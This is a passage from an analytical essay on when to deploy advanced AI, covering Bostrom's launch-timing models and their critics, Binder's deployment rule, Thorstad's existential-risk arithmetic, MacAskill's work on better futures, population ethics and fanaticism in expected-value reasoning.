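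The last adjustment reflects that ten extra years mean more to someone with 30 left than to someone with 1,390 left. Bostrom measures outcomes in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which are years of life weighted by how good they are. If x is now the total number of discounted QALYs a person gets, its utility is x^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), with γ = 0.26, a typical value from studies of people's health choices. This adjustment delays the launch slightly.

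The value 0.26 is far below the curvatures of 1 to 3 in the economic models, but those apply to consumption in a year and this one applies to the length of a whole life. With a γ of 1 or more, Bostrom's function would make immediate death infinitely bad, and nobody would accept any risk of it. Still, a γ of 0.26 implies a person quite willing to take risks. Bostrom says that few people would take an even chance of doubling their remaining life or dying on the spot, and a person with this γ would also refuse. But she would take the gamble if the chance of death were below about 40%, which many people would still find far too high.

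Even with all three adjustments, a society that starts with a 50% chance of killing everyone and waits the recommended 8.4 years still has a 20.6% chance of doing so when it launches.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

So far the model assumes that safety improves at a steady rate and that the system is ready to launch. In fact nobody can launch it yet, and researchers may learn much more once they have the finished system in front of them. Bostrom therefore separates the time until AGI exists from any pause between then and its wide release. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which he doesn't distinguish sharply from superintelligence.)

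In one scenario, safety research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI arrives. The rate then drops to 25% for a year, 5% for the next five years and 2% after that. With all the earlier adjustments in place, the best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, 1.3 years if it is 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%.

Each of these pauses ends exactly when one of the assumed periods of faster progress ends, so the finding that a short pause is best depends heavily on the schedule Bostrom chose. After 1.3 years, research has removed about 48% of the original risk. A society that started with a 50% risk launches when the risk is about 26%, because another year of research would remove only a twentieth of what remains.

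Bostrom also lets the decision-maker speed up the arrival of AGI. Suppose it would normally arrive in five years and the initial risk is 20%. The best plan is then to obtain AGI immediately and release it 1.3 years later, which Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Getting AGI early helps because the period of rapid safety progress can't start until the system exists.

The plan requires someone to stop just when the pressure to continue may be strongest. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, because such a pause ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, shorter than the 1.3-year pause in his own scenario with a 20% risk. A longer pause would need cooperation between rivals or government action, and he thinks government moratoriums are more likely to go wrong.

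The length of the best pause also depends on how dangerous the world is in the meantime. If weaker AI systems led to wars or new bioweapons and doubled the death rate, the best pause at 20% risk would fall from 1.3 years to about seven months.

In another version, nobody knows how risky the finished system is. Its initial risk is equally likely to be any of seven values between 1% and 99%. Whenever safety work removes another 20% of the risk, researchers run a test, and the probability that the system fails equals its current risk. A system with a 10% risk passes nine times out of ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight times out of ten, so a test hardly distinguishes them, though it is better at detecting very risky systems.

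Testing can bring the launch forward or delay it, because good results justify launching sooner and bad results justify waiting. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 1.5 years after AGI arrives to about 3 years, and lowers the average risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it brings the launch forward by about two years and raises the average risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Expected utility rises in both cases. As Bostrom points out, testing is only useful if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

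### Should the worst off decide the date?

People differ widely in how many years they have left, even if the average is 40. Suppose the initial risk is 50%, research removes 10% of it a year, and future years count as much as present ones. Bostrom's threshold formula implies that someone with ten years left should want to wait about four months and launch at a 48% risk. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years, until the risk is down to 13%. People living in poverty or misery should also want to launch sooner, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

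Many people think that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off, a view philosophers call prioritarianism. If the old, sick and poor are worse off, and an early launch is in their interest, giving them priority shortens the best delay before launch. Bostrom considers the objection that poor countries have younger populations, who have more time to wait. He replies that people in poor countries, though younger, have fewer years left on average than people in rich ones.

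It is less obvious that old people are worse off than young people, since they have already had more life. Bostrom imagines a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old who will both die at 30 without a treatment, but there is only one dose. Since both face the same total lifespan, the 10-year-old doesn't seem to have a stronger claim just because he has lived less so far. Bostrom therefore thinks total lifespan is a better measure of how fortunate someone is. Because of medical progress, today's young people in rich countries can expect to live longer in total than most of today's old people, so this measure also favors an earlier launch.

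The result would reverse on what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, that dying before about 70 is a misfortune but living far beyond 70 adds little. Very long lives would then be worth much less, and the young would have the most to lose, so the best launch date would be significantly later. Bostrom replies that extra years seem unattractive now because old age brings illness and loneliness, which the new medicine would remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that very old people value the life they have left, but it provides little evidence about whether a ninth century of life would be as valuable as the first.

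The argument from priority also depends on the benefits reaching the people it is meant to help. A poor 75-year-old gains nothing from an early launch if she can't afford the treatment.

### The limits Bostrom sets himself

Bostrom leaves the value of future generations for later work. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens, digital minds and the possibility that we live in a simulation, although he thinks they matter.

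His models treat the launch date as something one person could set. In practice, many actors influence it, and attempts to change it have other effects. He lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, might backfire. Development might move to less careful countries or into military programmes. Computing power might accumulate during the pause and make progress more explosive afterwards, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He mentions fewer possible benefits, such as more money for safety research. He therefore says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

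### Does the narrow scope protect a reckless conclusion?

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, calls the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". He expects readers to take the paper as a case for rushing, and if anyone attacks it as reckless, Bostrom can reply that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks authors are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially if superintelligence might arrive before the promised second half is published. He is particularly worried that the paper will encourage AI executives who already want to move fast.

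Bostrom answered a similar complaint from the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit when he posted the paper on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that he wouldn't argue that the paper's moral view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. But he said it may be one component of a more plausible view, and that if ethics is complicated, it makes sense to study the parts separately. He added that several of his earlier papers focused mostly on the impersonal view, which is even further from how governments make decisions.

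This is a fair defence of the calculations, and the paper states the restriction in its subtitle and abstract. It is a less convincing defence of the conclusions. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum, objected that Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without adding that this holds only on one moral view. When a patient dies in surgery, her children and everyone else live on, but a failed launch would kill everyone. The comparison therefore leaves out what the paper sets aside, and readers are more likely to remember the comparison than the restriction.

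Häggström's second objection is that people care about more than their own well-being. He thinks that if you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, most would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. He regards it as a form of paternalism to reply that they are confused about what they really want. Kulveit likewise pointed out that people want their children to be happy, the world to continue, and their surroundings to make sense.

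Bostrom accepts that people have such preferences but doubts that they change much. A grandmother may want a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but younger people may want an earlier one for their parents' sake, and he thinks the two roughly cancel. He also suggests that AI could explain the world better than anyone can now. Häggström replies that family concerns cancel only among people alive today, and that concern for later generations always favors caution.

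Even limited concern for future generations can greatly change how long people would choose to wait for advanced AI. A reader of Bostrom's online version reprogrammed the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls by 10% a year, they would wait about 11 years instead of eight months. By then the risk would be about 6%, and they could still expect to live another 1,008 years. Each person would give up 112 expected years, which is a large sacrifice, and another commenter argued from falling birth rates and saving habits that people care little about distant descendants. But these people would still live far longer than anyone does now, so even people who won't save more today might agree to the sacrifice.

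Individuals have a reason to hurry that humanity as a whole lacks. The average person in Bostrom's model has a 2.5% chance of dying each year, and humanity's yearly risk of extinction from other causes is presumably much lower, so waiting is far less dangerous for the species. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* had already warned that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity.

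### Killing 97% so that 3% can live for centuries

Bostrom explains in a footnote that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. One forum reader turned this into an objection. Suppose a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years per person, more than the 40 expected without the launch, so the simple model favors this deal just as it favors a 97% chance that everyone dies. The reader thought almost everyone would find the deal horrifying. Yet to someone who cares even slightly about future generations, the 97% chance that everyone dies looks worse, because under the deal the surviving 3% could rebuild.

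Bostrom replied that the model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. It doesn't account for how the years are distributed or whether extra years lose value. He also said that killing people may differ morally from letting technology advance, and that the deal would produce very unequal outcomes.

The first reply is correct, but as the reader pointed out, it doesn't remove the problem. If the initial risk is 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the basic timing model is when the risk is still 32%, and killing a third of humanity to benefit the rest is also horrifying. Allowing for the diminishing value of life-years (with γ = 0.26) doesn't help much by itself either, since it lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to 93%.

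Bostrom's distinction between killing people and letting technology advance is more promising, but it is a claim about how people may treat one another, which a sum of life-years doesn't capture. It also isn't clear that the distinction supports launching, because releasing a system with a 32% chance of killing everyone is also an act. Häggström criticises Bostrom for not raising the further question of whether a company may do this without people's consent.

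### Would superintelligence deliver the medicine?

All these results depend on a cure for ageing, and a very capable AI might still be slow to produce one. Some medical questions need long experiments on living people, and a ten-year trial takes ten years no matter who designs it. Bostrom makes a similar argument when he doubts that AI slightly below AGI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach people around the world. But in his models, the death rate falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old on the day of a successful launch.

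We can estimate how much this matters by adding a 20-year wait for the medicine, during which people die at the usual rate. If future years count in full, the break-even risk falls only from 97% to 95%, because most people would survive the wait and then gain a great many years of life. With 3% discounting, it falls from 44% to about 21%. The case for launching therefore holds up under a long wait only if people care about the distant future of their own lives almost as much as about the next few years.

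The medicine might also reach only a few people. Suppose that one person in twenty gets 1,400 more years and everyone else gets the usual 40. The average rises to 108 years, and the break-even risk is 63%. At that risk, nineteen people out of twenty would face a 63% chance of death for no extra years. Several forum commenters raised similar worries, and one added that whoever controlled the AI might use it to dominate everyone else permanently. Some failures could then be worse than death, but the model counts the worst failure as zero further years of life.

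Superintelligence may not be the only way to lengthen lives. Bostrom shows that if ordinary medicine had cut the death rate to 1 in 1,400 a year before AGI arrived, the best pause at 50% risk would lengthen from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a discount rate of 1.5%. One commenter complained that he treats this as a special case and never estimates how likely it is. The likelihood could matter a great deal, because a one-in-five chance of 1,400-year lives without superintelligence would give people now alive a life expectancy of 312 years and lower the break-even risk in the simple model to 78%.

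Bostrom agreed in the discussion that progress in longevity medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. But he noted that this progress has been slow so far, and that a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could kill the people waiting for it. If people could somehow become safe individually and collectively, he wrote, even a view that counts only existing people would favor a much slower and more cautious pace of AI development.

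## What changes when future generations count?

More than two decades before he compared superintelligence to bypass surgery, Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that safety should come far ahead of speed. He counted everyone who might ever live, and began by estimating how many people that could be.

The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around an average star, the supercluster could support 10²³ people at once. Bostrom also considers simulated people, whose minds would run on computers. He assumes that a very advanced civilisation could get 10⁴² operations per second from one star and that a human brain needs about 10¹⁷. Each star could then run 10²⁵ minds, and the whole supercluster 10³⁸. If each life lasts about a century, more than 10 trillion potential biological lives, or about 10²⁹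 simulated ones, are lost for every second of delay in settling the supercluster.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

Those numbers look like an argument for haste. But a delay loses only the lives that people would have lived during it, while extinction loses all of them. Suppose the future would last L years at a steady level. A delay of D years loses a fraction D/L of its value, and cutting the risk of extinction by Δ gains a fraction Δ. The delay is worth accepting if

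D < Δ · L

Galaxies last for billions of years. With L at one billion years and Δ at one percentage point, D is 10 million years, the figure Bostrom gives. He concludes that a utilitarian can replace "maximise expected utility" with "minimise existential risk".

Bostrom's argument applies even if relationships, character or beauty matter as well as pleasure, provided that twice as many good lives are roughly twice as good and that good lives count about equally whenever they occur. The second condition rules out the discount rates in the economic models. At 3% a year, 10³⁸ minds living 2,200 years from now would count for about as much as 10 billion people today. Light takes far longer than 2,200 years to cross the supercluster, so most of the lives that could fill it would come later and count for even less.

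Bostrom noted in 2003 that anyone who counts only existing people should put much more weight on speed, because a safe future that arrives after those people die does not benefit them. He works out that case in detail in his 2026 paper.

The figure of 10 million years also depends on nothing else killing humanity during the delay. If other dangers carry a 0.1% risk of extinction each year, waiting ten years lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point. A one-point improvement in AI safety would then justify a delay of only about ten years.

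### Binder's rule for when to launch

Damon Binder's model of AGI deployment is about this trade-off. Let P(t) be the probability that humanity survives other dangers until year t, and x(t) the risk that an AGI launched in that year causes a catastrophe. The chance that humanity realises its potential is

P(t) · (1 − x(t))

Each year of waiting shrinks P by the background risk b and raises 1 − x, the chance of a safe launch. Humanity should wait as long as the chance of a safe launch is growing by a larger percentage each year than b, and launch when the two are equal. If safety research lowers the AI risk at a steady rate r, that happens when the risk reaches

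x* = b/(b + r)

This is the threshold from Bostrom's 2026 paper, except that humanity's risk of extinction replaces the individual's risk of death and a successful launch removes all later danger. When research removes 10% of the remaining launch risk each year, people thinking of their own lives should launch once that risk falls to 18.6%. With a background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity should wait until the launch risk is about 1%. If the launch risk starts at 20%, that means waiting 29 years instead of eight months. Humanity would have about a 3% chance of going extinct from other causes during the wait, but the overall chance of success would be 96%, compared with 80% for an immediate launch.

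The rule favours waiting only while safety is improving and the rest of the world is fairly safe. With a background risk of 1% a year, the threshold for launching rises to about 9%. If background risk stays at 0.1% but research removes only 0.1% of the AI risk each year, humanity should launch at a 50% risk. If the background risk never falls, launching on any chance of success is eventually better than never launching.

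Binder also points out that publishing a safety technique could make a launch safe enough to tempt a government that fears for its own survival, but still much too dangerous for humanity as a whole.

### How long would the future last?

The calculations so far assume that humanity will last a very long time once it gets past AI. But if humanity faces the same risk m every year, its expected future is about 1/m years, by the same formula that gave Bostrom's healthy 20-year-olds another 1,400 years. Humanity can expect to last 1,000 years at a yearly risk of 0.1%, and 10,000 years at 0.01%. An expected future of a billion years requires a yearly risk of one in a billion.

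The philosopher David Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, uses this to challenge people who believe both that extinction risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. If each century is worth v and carries a risk r, the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, close to several well-known estimates for this century, the future is worth only four centuries on average. Halving this century's risk to 10%, with later risks unchanged, raises the chance of surviving the century by 10 percentage points. Surviving is worth five centuries on average (this one and four more), so the gain is half a century. Halving a 2% risk also gains half a century, because the chance of survival rises by one percentage point and surviving is worth 50 centuries. Even removing this century's risk entirely would gain only one century.

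Later centuries might be more valuable than this one, especially if humanity spreads through space. Thorstad considers a case in which the value of a century grows with the cube of time, as it might if settlers travelled outwards in every direction. In that case, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 60 times as much as the present century if the risk is 20% per century, and about 75 million times as much if it is 0.2%. Surprisingly, people who think the danger is permanently high therefore have less reason to spend money on reducing it.

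*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applies the same reasoning to published estimates. Bostrom calculated that if Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives over the next billion years, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that this is a reduction in cumulative risk, meaning the risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must average less than about 1.8 in a million. (Thorstad gives 1.6.) People alive today can affect the risk in this century, but probably have very little influence on the risk in the ten-millionth century. If the risk stays at 20% per century, the expected number of future lives in Bostrom's example falls from 10¹⁶ to 4 billion.

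Many estimates also ignore background risk, the other dangers that remain after a project has reduced one. Thorstad's example is a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for a $250 billion programme that removes 1% of the risk from engineered diseases. On their most favourable assumptions, the programme saves a year of life for 12.5 cents. If all dangers together carry a 20% risk per century, the cost rises to $50. If the programme reduces the risk only in this century, the cost rises to $250. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

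Finally, Thorstad objects that these estimates assume people will fill whatever space is available. Birth rates are falling almost everywhere, and in one projection he cites, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. That projection leaves out digital minds, and Thorstad grants that a digital population designed to expand could grow far larger.

### The time of perils

The usual reply is the "time of perils" hypothesis. It holds that humanity is unusually vulnerable now because it has powerful technology and little experience of controlling it, but that the risk will drop to a very low level if humanity survives this period. Thorstad calculates what cutting this century's risk by one-tenth would be worth if the hypothesis is true. The calculation assumes a risk of 20% per century during the dangerous period and gives values in centuries of human life.

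| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 5 centuries | 0.9 | 8.3 | 82 |
| 20 centuries | 0.1 | 0.4 | 3.0 |

(Thorstad gives the figure of 160 for a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula produces it for 0.01%.) The reply therefore works only if the danger soon falls almost to zero.

Thorstad doubts that it will. He argues that people who hope humanity will grow wiser are vague about how this would happen and how much it would help. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but probably not from a hostile superintelligence. He also criticises Aschenbrenner's early model of the pivot to safety because it makes consumption the source of danger, when most people who worry about extinction blame technology. The newer model by Trammell and Aschenbrenner largely meets this objection,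 since its risk rises directly with technology. But it still depends on governments spending wisely on safety, and Thorstad doubts that they will.

Thorstad leaves out the most important possibility here, that advanced AI itself might end the dangerous period. Binder's model assumes that a successful launch does so. If that is right, the period could be over within decades, and Thorstad's own formula makes a safe launch enormously valuable. But the launch would have to end nearly all danger permanently, including danger from later AI systems, and nobody has shown that it would.

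Even a small chance that the risk will fall changes the result. Suppose we are 99% sure that it will stay at 20% per century, but think there is a 1% chance that it will fall to one in a million per century after this one. Without that 1% chance, an extra percentage point of survival this century would be worth five years. With it, the extra point is worth about 10,000 years, because the unlikely long future is so much longer. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to put the chance of humanity lasting a billion years either very high or very low. This seems to me the best answer to Thorstad, though it makes the result depend on a small probability that nobody knows how to estimate, and relying on that probability becomes less comfortable as it gets smaller.

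### Good futures may fall far short of the best

Bostrom's 2003 argument and Binder's model both treat all futures in which humanity survives as about equally good. The philosopher William MacAskill disputes this in *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), the first essay in a series from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. He separates the chance of avoiding catastrophe from the value of the future if we avoid it, measured as a share of the best future humanity could realistically achieve.

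Suppose the chance of survival is 80% and the average surviving future is 10% as good as the best. MacAskill says both figures are close to his own views. Removing all risk of catastrophe would add 20% × 10%, or 2% of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising the average quality of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

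In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill defend giving such a low mark to a world without war, poverty or disease by listing mistakes that a rich and contented society could make. It might mistreat vast numbers of digital minds, for example, or fill the future with blissful beings who have no autonomy or friendships. In their simplest model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score on each is 0.5, but the average value of the future is only about 0.03, because a low score on any one factor pulls down the whole product.

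The result depends heavily on the choice to multiply the five factors. If we averaged them instead, the typical future would be worth 0.5. People may also aim for a good future rather than reach one by chance. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares this to powered flight, which is common even though very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft.

The 10% figure also has the uncomfortable implication that a 90% risk of extinction would be worth taking for a 10% chance of the best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill define these values by gambles, with extinction at 0 and the best future at 1. If the present course leads to a future worth 0.1, the break-even risk is therefore (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0), or 90%. They add that someone could accept this ranking and still think it wrong to impose the gamble on other people. But anyone who finds even the ranking absurd has a reason to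 think that ordinary good futures are worth much more than 10% of the best future's value.

MacAskill regards tractability as the weakest part of his case, since it is unclear what anyone can do now to make the distant future better. AI matters here because whoever controls the first very advanced systems might lock in values and institutions for a very long time. He suggests preventing small groups from seizing power, and making AI correctable while also giving it good values.

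Efforts to ensure survival can also conflict with efforts to improve the future. William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), imagine a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the whole future 5% worse through authoritarian control. The expected value is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 without the government and 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 with it. Someone who cared only about preventing catastrophe would choose the government, despite its lower expected value.

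### Futures worse than extinction

The factors in Moorhouse and MacAskill's simple model can't fall below zero, but the value of a future can, if enough people, animals or digital minds suffer terribly in it. Even a small chance of such a future can turn a favourable expected value into an unfavourable one. Suppose the present course is worth 1, and a launch has an 85% chance of utopia, worth 10, a 10% chance of extinction, worth 0, and a 5% chance of mass suffering. If we wrongly valued mass suffering at zero, launching would have an expected value of 8.5. If we valued it at −150, the expected value would fall by 7.5 to 1, the same as the present course. At any lower value, launching would have a lower expected value than the present course, even though utopia is 17 times as likely as mass suffering.

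The possibility of mass suffering also changes what counts as safety. A measure that prevents extinction but leaves the survivors under a permanent, cruel regime makes the outcome worse.

How bad such futures could be depends partly on whether value has limits. MacAskill and Assadi observe that making a wonderful society ten times larger doesn't seem to make it ten times better, while making a hellish one ten times larger does seem to make it about ten times worse. If value has an upper limit but no lower one, the worst possibility can dominate the expected value. About 10²² star systems are within reach. If a single flourishing society is already near the upper limit, a chance of more than one in 10²² that someone fills all of those systems with suffering would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. MacAskill and Assadi use this to cast doubt on the idea that value has a low upper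 limit, though it could equally cast doubt on giving such tiny probabilities decisive weight.

A more moderate approach gives suffering extra weight. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill weights suffering roughly four to ten times as heavily as happiness. He still suspects that improving good futures should usually come first, because he expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create great harm, and because ways to prevent mass suffering have proved hard to find. He says he is far from certain.

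### Three ways to rank the same futures

Comparing futures with different populations requires a view about whether extra lives make the world better. Mogensen compares three such views in *Moral demands and the far future*. Total utilitarians rank futures by the sum of everyone's welfare, while average utilitarians divide that sum by the number of people. Under the third view, which Mogensen calls the Axiological Asymmetry, adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse, but adding someone whose life is not worth living makes it worse.

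A made-up example shows how much these views can differ. In the first future, humanity dies out soon, after 10 billion people have lived shortened lives with a welfare of 5 each. In the second, 100 billion people live excellent lives at 20 each. In the third, 10 trillion people live, 99% of them at 10 and 1% in misery at −50. The table ignores people who have already died, and its last column counts only the misery, as a simple version of a suffering-focused view.

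| Future | Total welfare | Average welfare | Total misery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early extinction | 0.05 trillion | 5 | 0 |
| Small and excellent | 2 trillion | 20 | 0 |
| Vast and mixed | 94 trillion | 9.4 | −5 trillion |

Total utilitarians rank the vast future first by a wide margin and extinction last. Average utilitarians prefer the small future, and would see no loss in extinction if later people would have been as well off, on average, as everyone before them. Someone who counts only misery ranks the vast future last and is indifferent between the small future and extinction, although most people with suffering-focused views would also care about the people whom extinction kills.

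If the present course leads to the small future, successful AI to the vast one, and failed AI to early extinction, the break-even risk on the total view is about 98%. On the average view, it is below zero, so even a guaranteed success would be a mistake. Someone who counts only misery would also turn down a guaranteed success, because only the vast future contains misery, and would find the launch as good as the present course only if it were certain to end in extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that supporters of some suffering-focused and environmentalist views might similarly see any widespread settlement of space as a catastrophe.

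The three views agree more about the importance of the distant future than about what to do for it. Mogensen imagines a trillion people, each with a welfare of 10, of whom 100 billion have been born so far. We can either cure 1,000 of those already born, whose welfare would otherwise be zero, or take a small chance of making everyone born later 1% better off. Even on the average view, the second option is better if its chance of success exceeds about one in nine million. On the asymmetry view, the distant future matters because of the misery it may contain. Infantile Tay-Sachs disease, which kills children after great suffering, affects about one newborn in 320,000 in the United States. At that rate, 10¹⁶ future births would include more than 30 billion cases. Preventing them would matter enormously even to someone who sees no value in adding happy lives.

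## Can expected value handle tiny probabilities, infinite stakes and unknown odds?

In the reply to Thorstad, a 1% chance that extinction risk will fall almost to zero made survival about 2,000 times as valuable. The same arithmetic works with far smaller chances. If catastrophe is worth 0, building advanced AI has the higher expected value whenever its chance of success is above s/u, the value of the present course divided by the value of utopia. Suppose the present course supports 10 billion people at a time, and utopia would support the 10³⁸ simulated minds of Bostrom's 2003 estimate, for just as long and with lives just as good. Then s/u is 10⁻²⁸, and a launch with one chance in 10²⁷ of success would have the higher expected value even though it would almost certainly kill everyone.

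Philosophers call this kind of verdict fanatical. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) describes a donor with $2,000 who can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. The research has a tiny chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Expected value favours the research even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰. Most people recoil from this conclusion, but it is surprisingly hard to find a rule that avoids it without creating other problems.

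### The devil's deals

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on her deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. She accepts, and he offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 swaps she has less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of getting 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and she dies that night.

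There are only three ways to respond. On a *reckless* theory, the whole series of swaps is acceptable, because a big enough prize at any probability, however tiny, is better than any sure thing. On a *timid* theory, at least one swap is not worth making, which implies that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a very slight fall in probability. The third option is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the final ticket is not better than the first, which means giving up transitivity, one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions. Beckstead and Thomas set that option aside and examine the drawbacks of the first two.

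For someone who maximises expected value, whether to give up a sure thing for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a better prize depends on whether value has an upper limit. If value is unlimited, some prize is always more than a trillion times as good as the sure thing, which makes the gamble better. But if there is a limit and the sure thing is already close to it, no prize is good enough to justify the gamble. Jones's model with γ = 2 is timid about consumption in this sense, since even infinite wealth could not justify more than a 14% risk.

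### What an upper limit costs

A limit on utility therefore blocks fanaticism, but it has odd consequences even when no tiny probabilities are involved. Suppose a fair coin gives a person a very long happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ happy years are already close to the limit, raising the prize to 10⁸⁰ years adds almost no utility. A person with this utility function would turn down the larger prize if it meant one extra second of misery on tails.

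A limit on the total value of the world also makes choices depend on places that nobody can affect. If distant galaxies are full of flourishing civilisations, the world's value may already be near the limit, and ending extreme poverty on Earth would be a trivial improvement. Whether to launch an AI could likewise depend on how well aliens are doing.

Limiting how high value can go doesn't get rid of long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians believe that the past was also wonderful, but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. Its citizens can either modestly help everyone alive or choose an option that helps a few people if the conspiracy theory is true and no one otherwise. If the past was good, value is already near its limit, so helping everyone adds almost nothing. The better bet may therefore be the option that helps a few people in the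 unlikely case.

Another timid approach keeps value unlimited but ignores outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. But we can divide a likely outcome into many unlikely ones. "AI kills everyone" might have a probability of 5%, but each exact way and time it could happen has a probability close to zero, so a rule that ignored them all would ignore the catastrophe. Beckstead and Thomas fix this by ignoring only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes, except to break ties. Near the threshold, though, their rule still ranks saving one life above saving 10⁸⁰ lives at a probability a trillionth of a per cent lower.

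How much this matters depends on which kind of value is limited. It is fairly natural to think that one person can get only so much good out of money, and perhaps out of extra years of life. It is much harder to believe that rescuing the ten-billionth person matters less than rescuing the first, and harder still that extra suffering eventually stops making things worse. Economic models can therefore avoid fanaticism about consumption with a more plausible assumption than Bostrom's 2003 argument would need to avoid fanaticism about future people.

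### Could the long shot be right?

Wilkinson argues that we should accept fanaticism. He gives little weight to the intuition against it, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as with a rate of one in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss.

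Wilkinson's main argument is a dilemma. Suppose a long shot with a fixed tiny probability of success never beats a certain good of value v, however large the prize. If it can beat some smaller certain good, then multiplying all the values by the same number can reverse the ranking, even though the structure of the choice is the same. If it can't beat any certain good, there must be two probabilities, as close together as we like, such that no prize at the lower one beats even a trivial prize at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results harder to accept than fanaticism. He adds that people who reject fanaticism must let their decisions depend on what happened in ancient Egypt, for the same reason that a limit on value makes them depend on distant galaxies. They must often also refuse to rank two options the way they already know they would rank them if they learned more.

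The fanatic also has problems, such as the St Petersburg gamble. It pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, and the gamble is better than any prize it could pay. The fanatic would therefore give back whatever she won to play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory permits some gamble like this, whether or not it uses expected value.

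The philosopher Bradley Monton raises a more practical objection. Maximising expected value works well on average over many repeated gambles, but people live only once and don't have time for the average to emerge. Wilkinson replies that morality concerns how the whole world goes, which depends on countless people's choices, so even very long shots will eventually succeed if everyone takes them. This is a reasonable defence of speculative research grants but a poor one of a launch that might kill everyone, because the first failure would also remove the people who were supposed to take the later gambles.

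### When the total has no limit

Infinite value can also enter a calculation that doesn't explicitly involve eternity. Growiec and Prettner include a case with γ = 0.7, lower than most estimates, in which utility has no upper bound. The table gives the highest risk of immediate extinction that their planner would accept.

| Growth with AI | Discount rate 0.2% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
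| 5% | Not defined | Any risk below 100% | 40% | 22% |
| 10% | Not defined | Any risk below 100% | Any risk below 100% | 56% |
| 20% | Not defined | Any risk below 100% | Any risk below 100% | Any risk below 100% |

When consumption grows at rate g, utility in this model eventually grows at about (1 − γ)g, or 0.3g. With 20% growth, utility grows at 6% a year, which exceeds the 5% discount rate, so each future year adds more to the total than the year before and the sum is infinite. Welfare without AI is finite, because consumption grows at only 1.75% and utility at about 0.5%. Any chance of an infinite total beats a finite one, so the planner accepts a 99.9999% risk of extinction. At a discount rate of 0.2%, welfare is infinite even without AI, and expected value can't rank the options.

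The world does not change suddenly at the edge of these cells. With a 5% discount rate, Growiec and Prettner's formulas give a break-even risk of 56% for 10% growth and 96% for 16% growth. At about 16.7% growth, the total becomes infinite and the break-even risk reaches 100%.

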